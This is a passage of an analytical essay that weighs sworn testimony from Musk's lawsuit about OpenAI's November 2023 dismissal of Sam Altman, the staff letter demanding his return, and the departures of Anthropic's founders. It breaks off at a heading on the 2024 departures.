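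## Why OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023

Musk's lawsuit also produced most of the sworn evidence about the board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023. The directors gave a reason other than the danger of the technology, and they and their informants have mostly kept to it under oath. Many outsiders believed at the time that the directors were worried and wanted to stop a dangerous technology. If those outsiders were right, the dismissal is the most forceful expression in OpenAI's history of the belief that AI is dangerous, because directors can remove the person in charge, while an alarmed researcher can only resign.

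### Five days in November

OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members that autumn. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for the company. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, who worked at a Washington research centre on technology and security; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

- November 16 (Thursday): Sutskever and the three outside directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, according to Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (2026).
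- November 17: They told Altman on a video call, minutes before announcing it. They also took Brockman off the board, and he left the company within hours.
- November 18 and 19: While Altman negotiated over a return, the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic. On Sunday night they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch.
- November 20: Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered Altman and his colleagues jobs. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff, including Sutskever and Murati, signed a letter threatening to follow him.
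- November 21 and 22: The board agreed to rehire Altman, and he returned as chief executive. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats, while D'Angelo kept his.

The directors wrote in their announcement that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They gave no example. That Sunday, they added that his "lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company.

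### Sutskever's 52-page memo

Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever on October 1, 2025, and parts of his testimony are online as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He said he had raised his concerns with the outside directors, who then asked him for supporting screenshots. He assembled these into a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. When Musk's lawyer, Molo, asked what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever replied, "Termination". He said he had sent the memo as a disappearing email because he worried it would leak. He said he had not sent it to Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

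Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. It had not seemed feasible until several directors left in quick succession and a majority of the board was, in his words, "not obviously friendly with Sam". According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he also said at the trial that Altman's conduct did not serve "any grand goal", including safe AGI. That is the closest he came to connecting the memo with safety, and he was making a point about management. Executives who can't trust one another will struggle with any ambitious project.

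Most of the examples the lawyers read aloud are also about management. Sutskever complained that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, then a senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. He also faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Dario Amodei's conditions when Amodei, who was then at OpenAI, wanted to run all its research and have Brockman fired.

OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy then asked Sutskever how he knew what he had written, and his answers showed that he had relied on secondhand accounts. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. His claim that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour also came from her, and she was relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another executive. Sutskever had not asked Lightcap about it. He also had not spoken to several other people named in the memo because, he said, "it didn't occur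 to me". He told Eddy that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

The memo is therefore much better evidence that Sutskever distrusted Altman than that Altman deserved the distrust. That distrust went back to at least 2017, when Sutskever and Brockman told Altman that they couldn't fully trust his judgement.

### Toner on resistance to oversight

Toner said the dismissal had "no one single cause", in video testimony quoted in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). The directors had spoken of "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to the board's oversight. Toner said the process began with Sutskever's approach, but she already had grievances of her own by then.

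*'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) includes deposition extracts that describe several incidents before the dismissal. Toner said the board learned that Altman owned OpenAI's startup fund, which invested in other companies, only because people at a dinner had asked D'Angelo how it worked. Altman had been serving as a director who supposedly had no financial interest in OpenAI. In April 2023 he proposed that D'Angelo leave the board over a conflict of interest, although D'Angelo didn't have one by the test the directors had recently agreed. Toner concluded that Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" because D'Angelo had begun supervising them more actively. Altman also wanted to make a political donation of several hundred thousand dollars to Will Hurd, a former director whom he expected to rejoin the board, but dropped the idea after the outside directors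 objected.

Directors of any company might dismiss a chief executive over such things. Toner's account of the dispute over new directors is more specific to AI. The board had considered adding a safety specialist, and the candidates included Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board in 2026. Toner testified that Altman stalled, contributed significantly to a deadlock, and generally proposed people with backgrounds in commercial startups. This is some evidence for the priority belief, because she thought Altman cared less than she did about expert scrutiny of safety. But a chief executive who simply wanted friendlier directors would probably have acted the same way.

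Toner also spoke briefly about the adequacy belief. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that she called making AI models "more like alchemy than chemistry" and said the methods of OpenAI's internal safety board had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. This was faint praise, but she did not give it as the reason for the dismissal.

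### McCauley's six incidents

McCauley had joined the board in 2018, "cautiously optimistic" about its nonprofit structure. That structure depended on managers keeping the board informed, and she testified that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She grouped the board's concerns into "buckets": Altman's resistance to oversight, his lies, and complaints from senior staff. She said OpenAI had developed "a culture of lying and a culture of deceit" because people copied him (Field and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*).

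Her deposition also contains the nearest thing to a list of causes. In the exchange that Heath published, a lawyer put six incidents to her one at a time, and she confirmed that each had contributed:

1. Altman's delay over adding a safety expert to the board
2. his statement that the internal safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4
3. his failure to disclose that a test of GPT-4 had gone ahead in India without that board's review
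4. his failure to tell the directors before ChatGPT's release
5. his claim that McCauley had said Toner should obviously leave the board
6. his claim that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need a safety review

The lawyer chose the items and the wording, and McCauley mostly answered yes. A witness listing the causes unprompted might have chosen others or ranked these differently. The list omits the startup fund, for instance, though Field and Lopatto, in their notes on Toner's testimony, described Altman's lack of candour about it as the primary reason for the dismissal.

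In every item except the first, the charge against Altman is that he said something false or kept quiet. Because five of the six items are about safety or products, someone reading only the list could easily conclude instead that the board acted out of fear. McCauley came close to saying so when she said that "the stakes were going to get a lot higher" for AI safety while the board's control over the business was in doubt.

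In October 2023 Toner published a paper that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Altman then told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should resign, but McCauley denied having said so. This incident has the best witness, though it has nothing to do with safety. McCauley knew at first hand what she had said, whereas on the other incidents she depended on what colleagues told her or showed her.

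### Murati's complaints about management

Murati supplied much of the evidence against Altman, but she says she wanted him to stay as chief executive. She testified that he created chaos, was at times deceptive with her, and would tell one colleague one thing and the next "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She also said she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification for dismissing him.

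Field reported that Murati called her concerns "completely management related". She had wanted Altman to lead clearly and not undermine her ability to do her job. A document she wrote on September 30, 2022, supports this description. In it she complained of "constant panic" over projects and people, and asked Altman to tell her his worries directly rather than let her hear them from others.

In the same document Murati wrote that OpenAI's top goal was to bring in $100 million in revenue, and that in Altman's view "it didn't matter how we got to this number". She made the remark while arguing that OpenAI paid too little attention to what its users wanted. Her complaint was that the company was bad at making products, which is nearly the opposite of saying it was too eager to make them. Quoted alone, the remark sounds like an accusation that Altman put money ahead of safety.

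Toner's testimony is a reason to treat Murati's with some caution. Toner said that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her own team that her conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in their decision. Someone who helped remove a popular boss and then publicly backed his return has reason to describe her complaints as routine. The 2022 document doesn't have this problem, because Murati wrote it before she had a reason to play down her complaints.

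### What happened in the safety episodes

OpenAI and Microsoft shared a deployment safety board, which reviewed new models before release. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that this board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that Toner later learned it had approved only one. If Altman knew this, he told a serious lie, because the directors would have thought that two enhancements had passed a safety review when they had not. But he may have been careless or misinformed. The directors could not tell which, because they never asked him before they dismissed him.

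Microsoft committed the breach in India by testing GPT-4 there without the committee's approval, and Altman did not tell the directors. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists this among the red flags that led to the dismissal. The test is the clearest case of a safety procedure failing in practice, so it bears on the adequacy belief as well as on trust. The directors may have concluded that the committee was a weak safeguard because Microsoft, its co-founder, could ignore it. But McCauley confirmed the failure to disclose the test, rather than the test itself, as a cause.

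ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 produced the most quoted testimony. Toner learned of the launch from screenshots on Twitter. She was used to the board being poorly informed, so she wasn't surprised, but it persuaded her that Altman "was not motivated" to help the directors oversee the company, Robertson and colleagues reported. Shivon Zilis, then also a director, testified that the whole board had expressed "extreme concern" about a launch "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so her testimony alone would be weak evidence in this lawsuit, but Toner agrees with her on this point. Neither reported being frightened of ChatGPT itself. The directors had watched a demonstration of GPT-4, a stronger model, that summer.

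The episode that came up most often at the trial involved GPT-4 Turbo, which Altman announced shortly before his dismissal. Murati testified that he told her OpenAI's legal department had decided the model did not need to go to the deployment safety board, and that this was false. She made sure it went through the review anyway, according to AI Directory's *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review*. Molo asked David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert paid by Musk, to assume that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was necessary. Schizer answered that no board should accept such conduct, but if Murati is right, the review did take place.

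Sutskever included the same episode in his memo, under a heading about Altman lying to Murati about the opinion of Jason Kwon, the executive who had supposedly cleared the model. Sutskever never asked Kwon. Under questioning, he admitted that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed it. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it", he said, though he had learned nothing since that changed his view.

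Murati is the source of all three accounts of the GPT-4 Turbo story. She told it, Sutskever wrote it down, and McCauley said that the directors "saw screenshots to that effect", but those were Sutskever's screenshots, which came from Murati. If each independent witness tripled the odds that the story is true, to use an invented figure, someone starting at even odds would reach 96% with three independent witnesses but only 75% with one witness whose account two others repeat. The screenshots add some evidence beyond Murati's word because they preserve what people wrote at the time, but she chose which ones to pass on.

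### Altman's account and Shear's denial

Altman testified that the dismissal came as a complete shock. The directors would tell him only that he had not been consistently candid, according to Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. He warned them that announcing the dismissal in a blog post would cause chaos. He said of his earlier dealings with the board, "I feel badly for the misunderstandings". He also said that he had held the startup fund temporarily and never received money from it. He said he held it because he was the only executive without OpenAI shares and anyone else's ownership would have had adverse tax consequences. This answers the suspicion that he was enriching himself, but doesn't explain why the directors had to find out about his ownership from someone else.

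The incidents may have been misunderstandings, but there were many of them, and they tended to leave the directors knowing less than they should have. However, the directors never tested Altman's explanation. Toner conceded at the trial that they had not let Altman or Brockman give their side and had not looked at either man's personnel file. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience.

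Shear, who took over on November 19, said publicly the next day that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. His statement is some evidence, because his likely source was the directors who had just hired him. But he would probably have wanted to say this whether or not it was true, since he was trying to keep the company together while its staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and a quarrel over whether their work endangered humanity would have made that harder.

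### The WilmerHale review

As part of the deal for his return, Altman agreed to an investigation. On December 8, 2023, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI announced the results in March 2024. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust between the old board and Altman, not to worries about "product safety or security", the speed of development or the company's finances. It also concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

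Most items on McCauley's list concern safety reviews or launches. The list and the summary can both be true if the directors cared about those episodes mainly because Altman had misled them. But the summary is blunter than the testimony. McCauley swore that the failure to add a safety expert had "exacerbated" the board's concerns, and it is odd to describe that as having nothing to do with safety.

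WilmerHale also found that the old board's announcement had accurately described its decision and its reasons. This finding deserves more weight than the rest of the summary because Altman's supporters gained nothing from it. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) reported that Bret Taylor, the new chairman, told journalists that the old board had acted in good faith. So the people who reinstated Altman accepted that the directors who dismissed him had lost confidence in his candour, though they did not say whether that loss of confidence was justified.

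OpenAI published a summary of a few hundred words but not the report itself. The public therefore has no finding on how many GPT-4 enhancements the safety board had approved, what Kwon had said about GPT-4 Turbo, or whether any particular statement of Altman's was false. *The New Yorker* reported in 2026 that Altman remembered the new directors receiving oral briefings on the details, and that someone else involved disputed this. Zilis testified that the aftermath troubled her most because, in her view, OpenAI had not told the public what really happened.

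There are also doubts about the people who commissioned the review. McCauley had worried that Taylor could not be impartial, because Altman had earlier proposed him as a director and, as she recalled, Taylor had mentioned that he and Altman had known each other for a long time. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to question Taylor's independence, but had been too far removed from the investigation to judge it. A committee that wanted to keep Altman and reassure customers would have liked a finding that safety wasn't the issue. That is a reason to rely on the summary only where other evidence agrees with it.

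### The Q* reports

On November 22, 2023, news reports citing people inside OpenAI said that staff researchers had warned the board about Q* in a letter shortly before the dismissal. Q* (pronounced "Q-star") was an internal project that could reportedly solve grade-school mathematics problems. The reports suggested that the directors had removed Altman because they had learned of a dangerous breakthrough. If that were true, the dismissal would be strong evidence for the danger belief.

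No sworn account made public so far supports the Q* explanation. Q* is not among McCauley's six incidents or the causes Toner described. Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote his memo to persuade the directors that Altman had to go, so he would have had an obvious reason to include an alarming discovery that Altman had mishandled. The passages that lawyers read from the memo concern lying and management. Musk's lawyers also had good reason to ask about a letter from frightened researchers.

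The court has released only parts of the depositions, and the lawyers did not leave copies of the full memo circulating, so a mention of Q* may still appear. Researchers may also have sent a letter that made little difference. But the reports claimed that the letter helped cause the dismissal, and the people who dismissed Altman have now given their reasons under oath without citing the letter.

### What the witnesses stood to gain or lose

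Sutskever appears to have risked more money than anyone. In a text exchange from the week of the dismissal, Heath found an estimate by Lightcap that buying out the staff's shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's. The difference implies he had about $4 billion in vested equity. It would have lost much of its value if OpenAI had collapsed, which looked likely by the Monday.

Sutskever's part in the dismissal is strong evidence of conviction only if he knew he was risking $4 billion. He testified that he had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way" about the dismissal, and that on the Saturday he was not worried about his equity. This suggests that he expected a quiet change of chief executive and did not knowingly take that risk. He changed sides when he saw the danger to the company.

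Sutskever also had a grievance against Altman, who had reduced his role in October 2023. In the memo, Sutskever accused Altman of undermining him and setting Pachocki against him. Resentment could have made him judge Altman more harshly or influenced the timing, but it can't have started his doubts if he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He explained the timing by saying he was waiting for a board with fewer of Altman's friends on it, and people don't usually invent explanations that make them look calculating.

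Two of the other three directors who voted also had reason to feel threatened. Altman had tried to remove D'Angelo in April, and in October he and Sutskever discussed removing Toner. Sutskever testified that he had at one point supported removing her because he thought her praise of Anthropic was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. The dismissal can therefore be read as pre-emptive. But the directors accused Altman of trying to push out directors who asked questions, and the same facts also support that accusation. Sutskever and Toner were less likely to have belonged to a settled faction, since they had been at odds so recently.

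By the time they testified, Sutskever and Murati each ran a rival AI company, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab respectively, and could benefit if customers or recruits came to distrust Altman. But Sutskever had a larger financial interest in OpenAI doing well. His OpenAI stake was worth about $7 billion by May 2026, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Neither rival company existed in 2022 or 2023, so competition between them and OpenAI can't explain what Sutskever and Murati wrote in those years.

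Hindsight may have affected all the testimony. The witnesses gave their depositions in 2025, when they knew that the dismissal had failed and that critics had called it reckless. A consistent pattern of dishonesty is easier to defend as a reason for the dismissal than a mix of irritations. Documents from the time provide a partial check, and they agree with the testimony on the main point. Murati complained in 2022 that Altman went around her, Sutskever accused him of lying in his memo to the board, and the directors cited a lack of candour when they announced the decision.

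D'Angelo's view is missing. He voted for the dismissal and was still a director in March 2024, when Taylor announced that the board had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. D'Angelo may have decided that he had been wrong about Altman, or that OpenAI could not survive without him.

### Distrust of Altman or fear of AI

The four witnesses' testimony is strong evidence that the board distrusted Altman, but weak evidence that it believed AI was dangerous. Most of what they said would apply, with few changes, to a chief executive at a bank. If the bank's directors dismissed him for failing to disclose that he owned a fund, misreporting what the risk committee had approved, and misrepresenting what a colleague had said, nobody would conclude that they were afraid of banking.

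The directors had already cited Altman's lack of candour in November 2023, before there was any lawsuit. The lawsuit may explain some of the focus on dishonesty, because Musk's lawyers needed witnesses to it and the judge kept existential risk out of the trial, so testimony about fear of AI had little chance of being heard. But in November 2023 the directors were losing an argument with their own staff, many of whom had joined OpenAI because of its mission. If they had believed that Altman was about to release something dangerous, saying so would have been their best defence. Lawyers may have advised them to say as little as possible, but the explanation they added on the Sunday was again about transparency.

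Some evidence suggests that the directors were also worried about AGI. Late that Sunday night or early on Monday, Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and just didn't want his "hand on agi". She was reporting their views second-hand, but in private and within hours of hearing them. The directors acted because they distrusted Altman, and part of their concern was what he might one day control. A belief in the power of AGI may be why they thought dismissing him was worth such a risk to the company.

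The directors probably didn't share that belief equally. Sutskever recalled that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back, Toner replied that this would be consistent with the mission. Only someone who thinks that AGI in the wrong hands could be worse than no OpenAI would say that. He also remembered her as the director most in favour of merging with Anthropic. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, and when Eddy asked him whether destroying the company would have served its mission, he said that his answer at that point was "definitely 'No'".

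## The staff letter demanding Altman's return

Most of OpenAI's employees also objected to destroying the company. On November 20, 2023, three days after Altman's dismissal, they sent the directors an open letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. About 745 of roughly 770 employees (97%) signed it.

The letter is most naturally read as showing that nearly everyone at OpenAI trusted Altman and rejected the board's concerns about his honesty. If so, it is strong evidence for the belief that he could be trusted, because hundreds of people who worked for him contradicted the four directors who had dismissed him.

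### What the signers wrote

*An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, an online essay, reprints the full letter. The signers wrote that the directors' conduct had shown they "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". They complained that the directors had never given written evidence for their allegations, had negotiated in bad faith and had replaced Murati as interim chief executive within two days. They also objected that the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

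The signers accused only the directors. They did not write that Altman was honest or that they trusted him, so an employee who thought he was a liar could sign without misstating that opinion. Their threat to resign was also loosely worded. They wrote that they "may choose to resign", and then that they would take this step "imminently" if the board didn't meet their demands.

Reported signature counts differ mainly because reporters counted at different times. The published copy had 599, according to Silicon Republic. The Decoder (2023) first gave about 650 and then 730, both from employees' posts on Twitter. Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) reported at least 725, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt over Sam Altman's ousting* (2023) reported 747 by the end of Monday. The differences among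 the later figures hardly matter, since even 725 would be 94% of the staff.

### Three signers' explanations under oath

Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, signed the letter threatening to join Microsoft. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness in May 2026. According to SarkariForms, she told the jury that she had signed only because she feared that without Altman the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to be even less committed to safety. She had understood that his return was the best way for OpenAI "to not disintegrate".

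Campbell left OpenAI a year later, when it was closing its safety teams, which may have made her less willing to admit that she had once supported Altman. But she testified that Musk's company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. That didn't help Musk's side, which had called her, so she probably wasn't shaping her answers to suit him.

Sutskever's signature is more surprising. He had recently accused Altman of a pattern of lying and voted to dismiss him, and he was now demanding that every director resign, including himself. Ortutay and O'Brien reported that he testified he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. On the day of the letter, he wrote publicly that he deeply regretted taking part in the board's actions and had never meant to harm OpenAI, but he did not write that his accusations had been wrong. He is the clearest case of someone who distrusted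 Altman and still signed, because he had put his accusations in a memo before the dismissal.

Murati also testified that "OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart," according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos, distrust among top executives*. Whether she trusted Altman is less clear. She complained about him under oath but said she had wanted him to remain chief executive, while Field reported evidence that she had privately supported the board's decision at first.

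These three people show that employees could sign for reasons other than trust in Altman, but not how common that was. They testified because lawyers thought they had useful information about him, and two of them had supplied the evidence the board acted on. Hundreds of engineers and salespeople who may never have spoken privately with Altman also signed, and lawyers have not asked them for their reasons.

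### Money, job offers and a public count

Many OpenAI employees were about to become rich through a tender offer, an arranged sale that lets staff of a private company sell their shares for cash. The investment firm Thrive Capital, and possibly others, had offered to buy shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The sale was due to close at the beginning of December, and the buyers had not yet sent the money. Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman.

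Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* puts a typical equity package at $2 million over four years, on top of a salary that usually started at $300,000. Both this article and DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) summarise interviews by Business Insider. The DailyAI article quotes one employee as saying that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that "millions and millions of dollars" were at stake. A former employee called the threat to leave "sort of a bluff". These remarks are anonymous and come from one set of interviews, so the two articles count as one source. Still, the first employee was admitting to a selfish motive, which people seldom invent.

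Microsoft's offer meant that employees who signed the letter risked little, even if the board refused to give way. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, promised to match OpenAI employees' pay, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft employees angered by plans to hire OpenAI staff* (2023). Another Fortune (2023) article reported that Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, made a similar offer.

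But few of the staff seem to have wanted to move to Microsoft. According to Sohail, Microsoft's promise was only verbal, and one employee doubted that it would pay for lost equity. Microsoft may have been more generous than this employee expected. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, acknowledged at the trial that he had offered up to $29 billion to bring over Altman and others. But if employees believed when they signed the letter that only Altman's return would save their shares, they had a strong reason to sign whatever they thought of him.

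The staff had also heard mostly one side. According to The Mendocino Voice, McCauley testified that the directors received reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup". In a 2024 interview on the TED AI Show podcast, Toner said staff were told that either Altman would return at once with a board of his choosing or the company would be destroyed. She pointed out that neither happened.

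Toner added that employees were afraid to oppose Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics. She had reason to prefer this explanation, since the signers had called her incompetent. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* accepts that fear and self-interest played some part, but argues that she had not shown that they explained nearly all the support for Altman. It also suggests that a reporter could find a handful of frightened employees at almost any large company.

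Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, was one of the few who didn't sign. He said there was pressure to do so, according to *OpenAI #8*, an issue of the newsletter TheZvi. OpenAI dismissed him a few months later, and he said it had questioned him about his team's "loyalty to the company", according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. His dismissal is only weak evidence that refusing to sign was dangerous, because he said in his interview with Patel that OpenAI's stated reasons were a document he had shared for feedback and an earlier warning over a security memo.

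### Preference falsification

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for misstating one's views because others are watching. In his book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argues that people deciding what to say in public weigh three things: how far their statement will affect the outcome, how others will treat them for it, and how uncomfortable it is to misrepresent themselves. In a large group, one person's statement hardly affects the outcome, so the other two considerations determine what that person says.

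How hard it is to dissent also depends on how many others dissent. Kuran supposes that each person will publicly support a position once enough others do, and that this threshold varies from person to person. When people with low thresholds declare their support, they raise the total past the thresholds of others, and a group can end up looking unanimous when many of its members privately disagree. Kuran applied this to Eastern Europe in 1989, where governments that had seemed secure fell within months once people saw how many others opposed them.

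OpenAI employees posted running totals of the signatures on Twitter. As the total rose from 599 to 747, the number of employees who hadn't signed fell from about 171 to about 23, and Altman might soon be their boss again. The totals would have risen in the same way if people had simply read the letter at different times and agreed with it, so the rise alone doesn't show that anyone gave in to pressure.

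By their own accounts, Campbell and Sutskever wanted Altman to return because they thought the company would otherwise collapse. This was not preference falsification, because they sincerely wanted what the letter demanded. Outsiders who took their signatures as votes of confidence in Altman inferred something the two hadn't written. The term fits only employees who would have preferred that he stay away but signed because they were afraid to stand out, and nobody knows how many did so.

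### How much the 97% can reveal about trust

Suppose 99% of the staff who trusted Altman would sign the letter. If only 10% of those who distrusted him would also sign, a signature has a likelihood ratio of 9.9 and raises the probability that the signer trusted him from 50% to 91%. If 95% of those who distrusted him would sign, the ratio is 1.04 and the probability rises from 50% to only 51%.

The same assumptions determine what the total implies about the whole staff. Let *t* be the share who trusted Altman, *a* the probability that one of them signed, and *b* the probability that someone who distrusted him signed. Then

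0.97 = *a* × *t* + *b* × (1 − *t*), which gives *t* = (0.97 − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

With *a* fixed at 0.99, different invented values of *b* give very different results:

| Share of distrustful staff who would sign (*b*) | Likelihood ratio of one signature | Implied share of staff who trusted Altman (*t*) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9 | 98% |
| 80% | 1.2 | 89% |
| 95% | 1.04 | 50% |
| 96% | 1.03 | 33% |

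The letter therefore can't show how many people trusted Altman unless we already know how likely the others were to sign. If they would have signed at almost the same rate, the 97% figure is compatible with an evenly divided staff. But the table also shows that even if four in five of the people who distrusted him would have signed, a large majority of the staff must have trusted him. Most of the staff could have distrusted him only if almost none of those who did refused to sign.

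That is possible, because the fear of collapse and the tender offer gave nearly everyone the same reasons to sign. But it is a strong assumption, and Sutskever's signature is only one case in its favor. Dividing employees into two groups is also too simple, since many probably had no settled opinion of Altman's honesty.

### Signers who meant it

SemiAnalysis reported that most employees, including Murati, publicly declared their support for Altman and Brockman on the Saturday night, before Microsoft made its job offer or anyone circulated a letter. It called this "the night of a hundred hearts". The job offer therefore can't have been the origin of their support, but the other pressures could have played a part, because the messages were public and the tender offer was already at risk.

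Resignations are better evidence than signatures or messages because people give up more by resigning. Brockman and two leading researchers on OpenAI's models, Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, resigned within hours of Altman's dismissal. They had no offer from Microsoft then and could not be sure that Altman would return. But they were not typical employees, and each could expect to find well-paid work elsewhere.

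There is less doubt that the signers were sincerely angry at the board. The directors had dismissed a popular chief executive without explaining why, and had then changed his replacement over a weekend. Aschenbrenner, who resisted the pressure to sign, agreed that the directors should have resigned, but he wanted more supervision of Altman than the signers had asked for. According to TheZvi's newsletter, he objected that they had not asked for an independent board to replace the old one. They had in fact asked for two "independent" directors, but they suggested Bret Taylor and Will Hurd, both of whom Altman had earlier wanted on the board.

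Geoffrey Irving, who had worked for Altman for two years, did not face these pressures because he had left OpenAI. He wrote that Altman had always been nice to him but had lied to him on various occasions. This is one person's opinion, but he gave it under his own name and with no tender offer depending on it.

### What the staff put first

The letter is much better evidence of how much priority the staff gave to OpenAI's survival. They knew that the directors had accused Altman of a lack of candour and would not explain why. Nearly all of them chose to keep the company together rather than accept the board's judgement without an explanation. The signers who distrusted Altman are especially good evidence of this, because they accepted a leader they had doubts about in order to save the company.

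Staff could sign the letter without ranking OpenAI's survival above safety. OpenAI's charter, adopted in 2018, commits it to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to building AGI and to help that rival instead. The directors could therefore argue that the mission might not require OpenAI to survive. But an employee could accept that principle and still think that a collapse in November 2023 would leave the work to someone less careful. Campbell signed for this reason, while the employee quoted by DailyAI was thinking of his shares.

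## Departures from OpenAI's safety teams, 2020 to 2024

The employees who signed the letter never had to carry out their threat to leave, because Altman returned. But many of the people responsible for safety at OpenAI did leave between 2020 and 2024. They gave quite different reasons, and one of them was dismissed, though newspapers often grouped the departures together as an exodus.

### The group that founded Anthropic

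Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 with several colleagues to start Anthropic. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Daniela said that seven people had moved over together, and that they wanted to make "a focused research bet" with a small group who agreed about AI safety. They were betting that AI models would keep improving as developers made them larger, and that the way to learn about safety was to study those large models. Dario said they had been making this bet inside a larger organisation and wanted an organisation that "could make all its strategic decisions" around it. Neither criticised OpenAI when explaining why they left.

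Amodei's later explanations for leaving are harsher. In early 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that OpenAI's leaders had accepted the argument for larger models, but that his group "didn't feel that the leadership there was taking these things seriously". He was referring to making the models controllable and managing how people and governments used them. In another interview, transcribed by CEO Interviews, he said that disagreements over safety were "not sufficient to leave" and that he left because he couldn't trust the leaders' honesty. Business Today (2026) reported that by June 2026 he was asking why anyone would argue with people when "you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them".

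He may just have been polite in 2022. But Anthropic has since become OpenAI's main competitor, and a story about dishonest leaders helps a competitor more than one about research focus. His distrust is at least plausible, since Sutskever and Brockman had told Altman in 2017 that they couldn't fully trust his judgement. *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) cites a book by the journalist Karen Hao in which the Amodeis describe Altman's tactics as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse", though this is their own account.

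Some people think Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build AI more safely, and others think they left to build it under their own control. Amodei's best evidence for the first view is Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that, shortly before ChatGPT came out, Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety and didn't want to start a race. If so, Anthropic gave up a chance to be first with the kind of product that made OpenAI famous.

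The best evidence that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to gain control comes from Sutskever's deposition, in which he said Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. According to NDTV, Amodei has also advised people with a strong idea to go their own way so they don't have to answer for anyone else's mistakes. But someone who thinks that AI will be extremely powerful and that his bosses are careless has a safety reason for wanting control. Only a decision that forced the founders to choose between control and safety could distinguish the two explanations, and leaving OpenAI didn't force that choice because it gave them both.

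The departure is weaker evidence that the founders already expected a catastrophe. In the 2022 podcast, Amodei called the argument that AI could threaten humanity "at least potentially legitimate", and he wasn't sure there was much value in talking about it a lot at that point. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on this danger, so its listeners would have welcomed a stronger statement. Amodei was probably less sure of the danger then than he is now, or at least he thought it a poor guide to what his company should work on.

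### What the people who left in 2024 said

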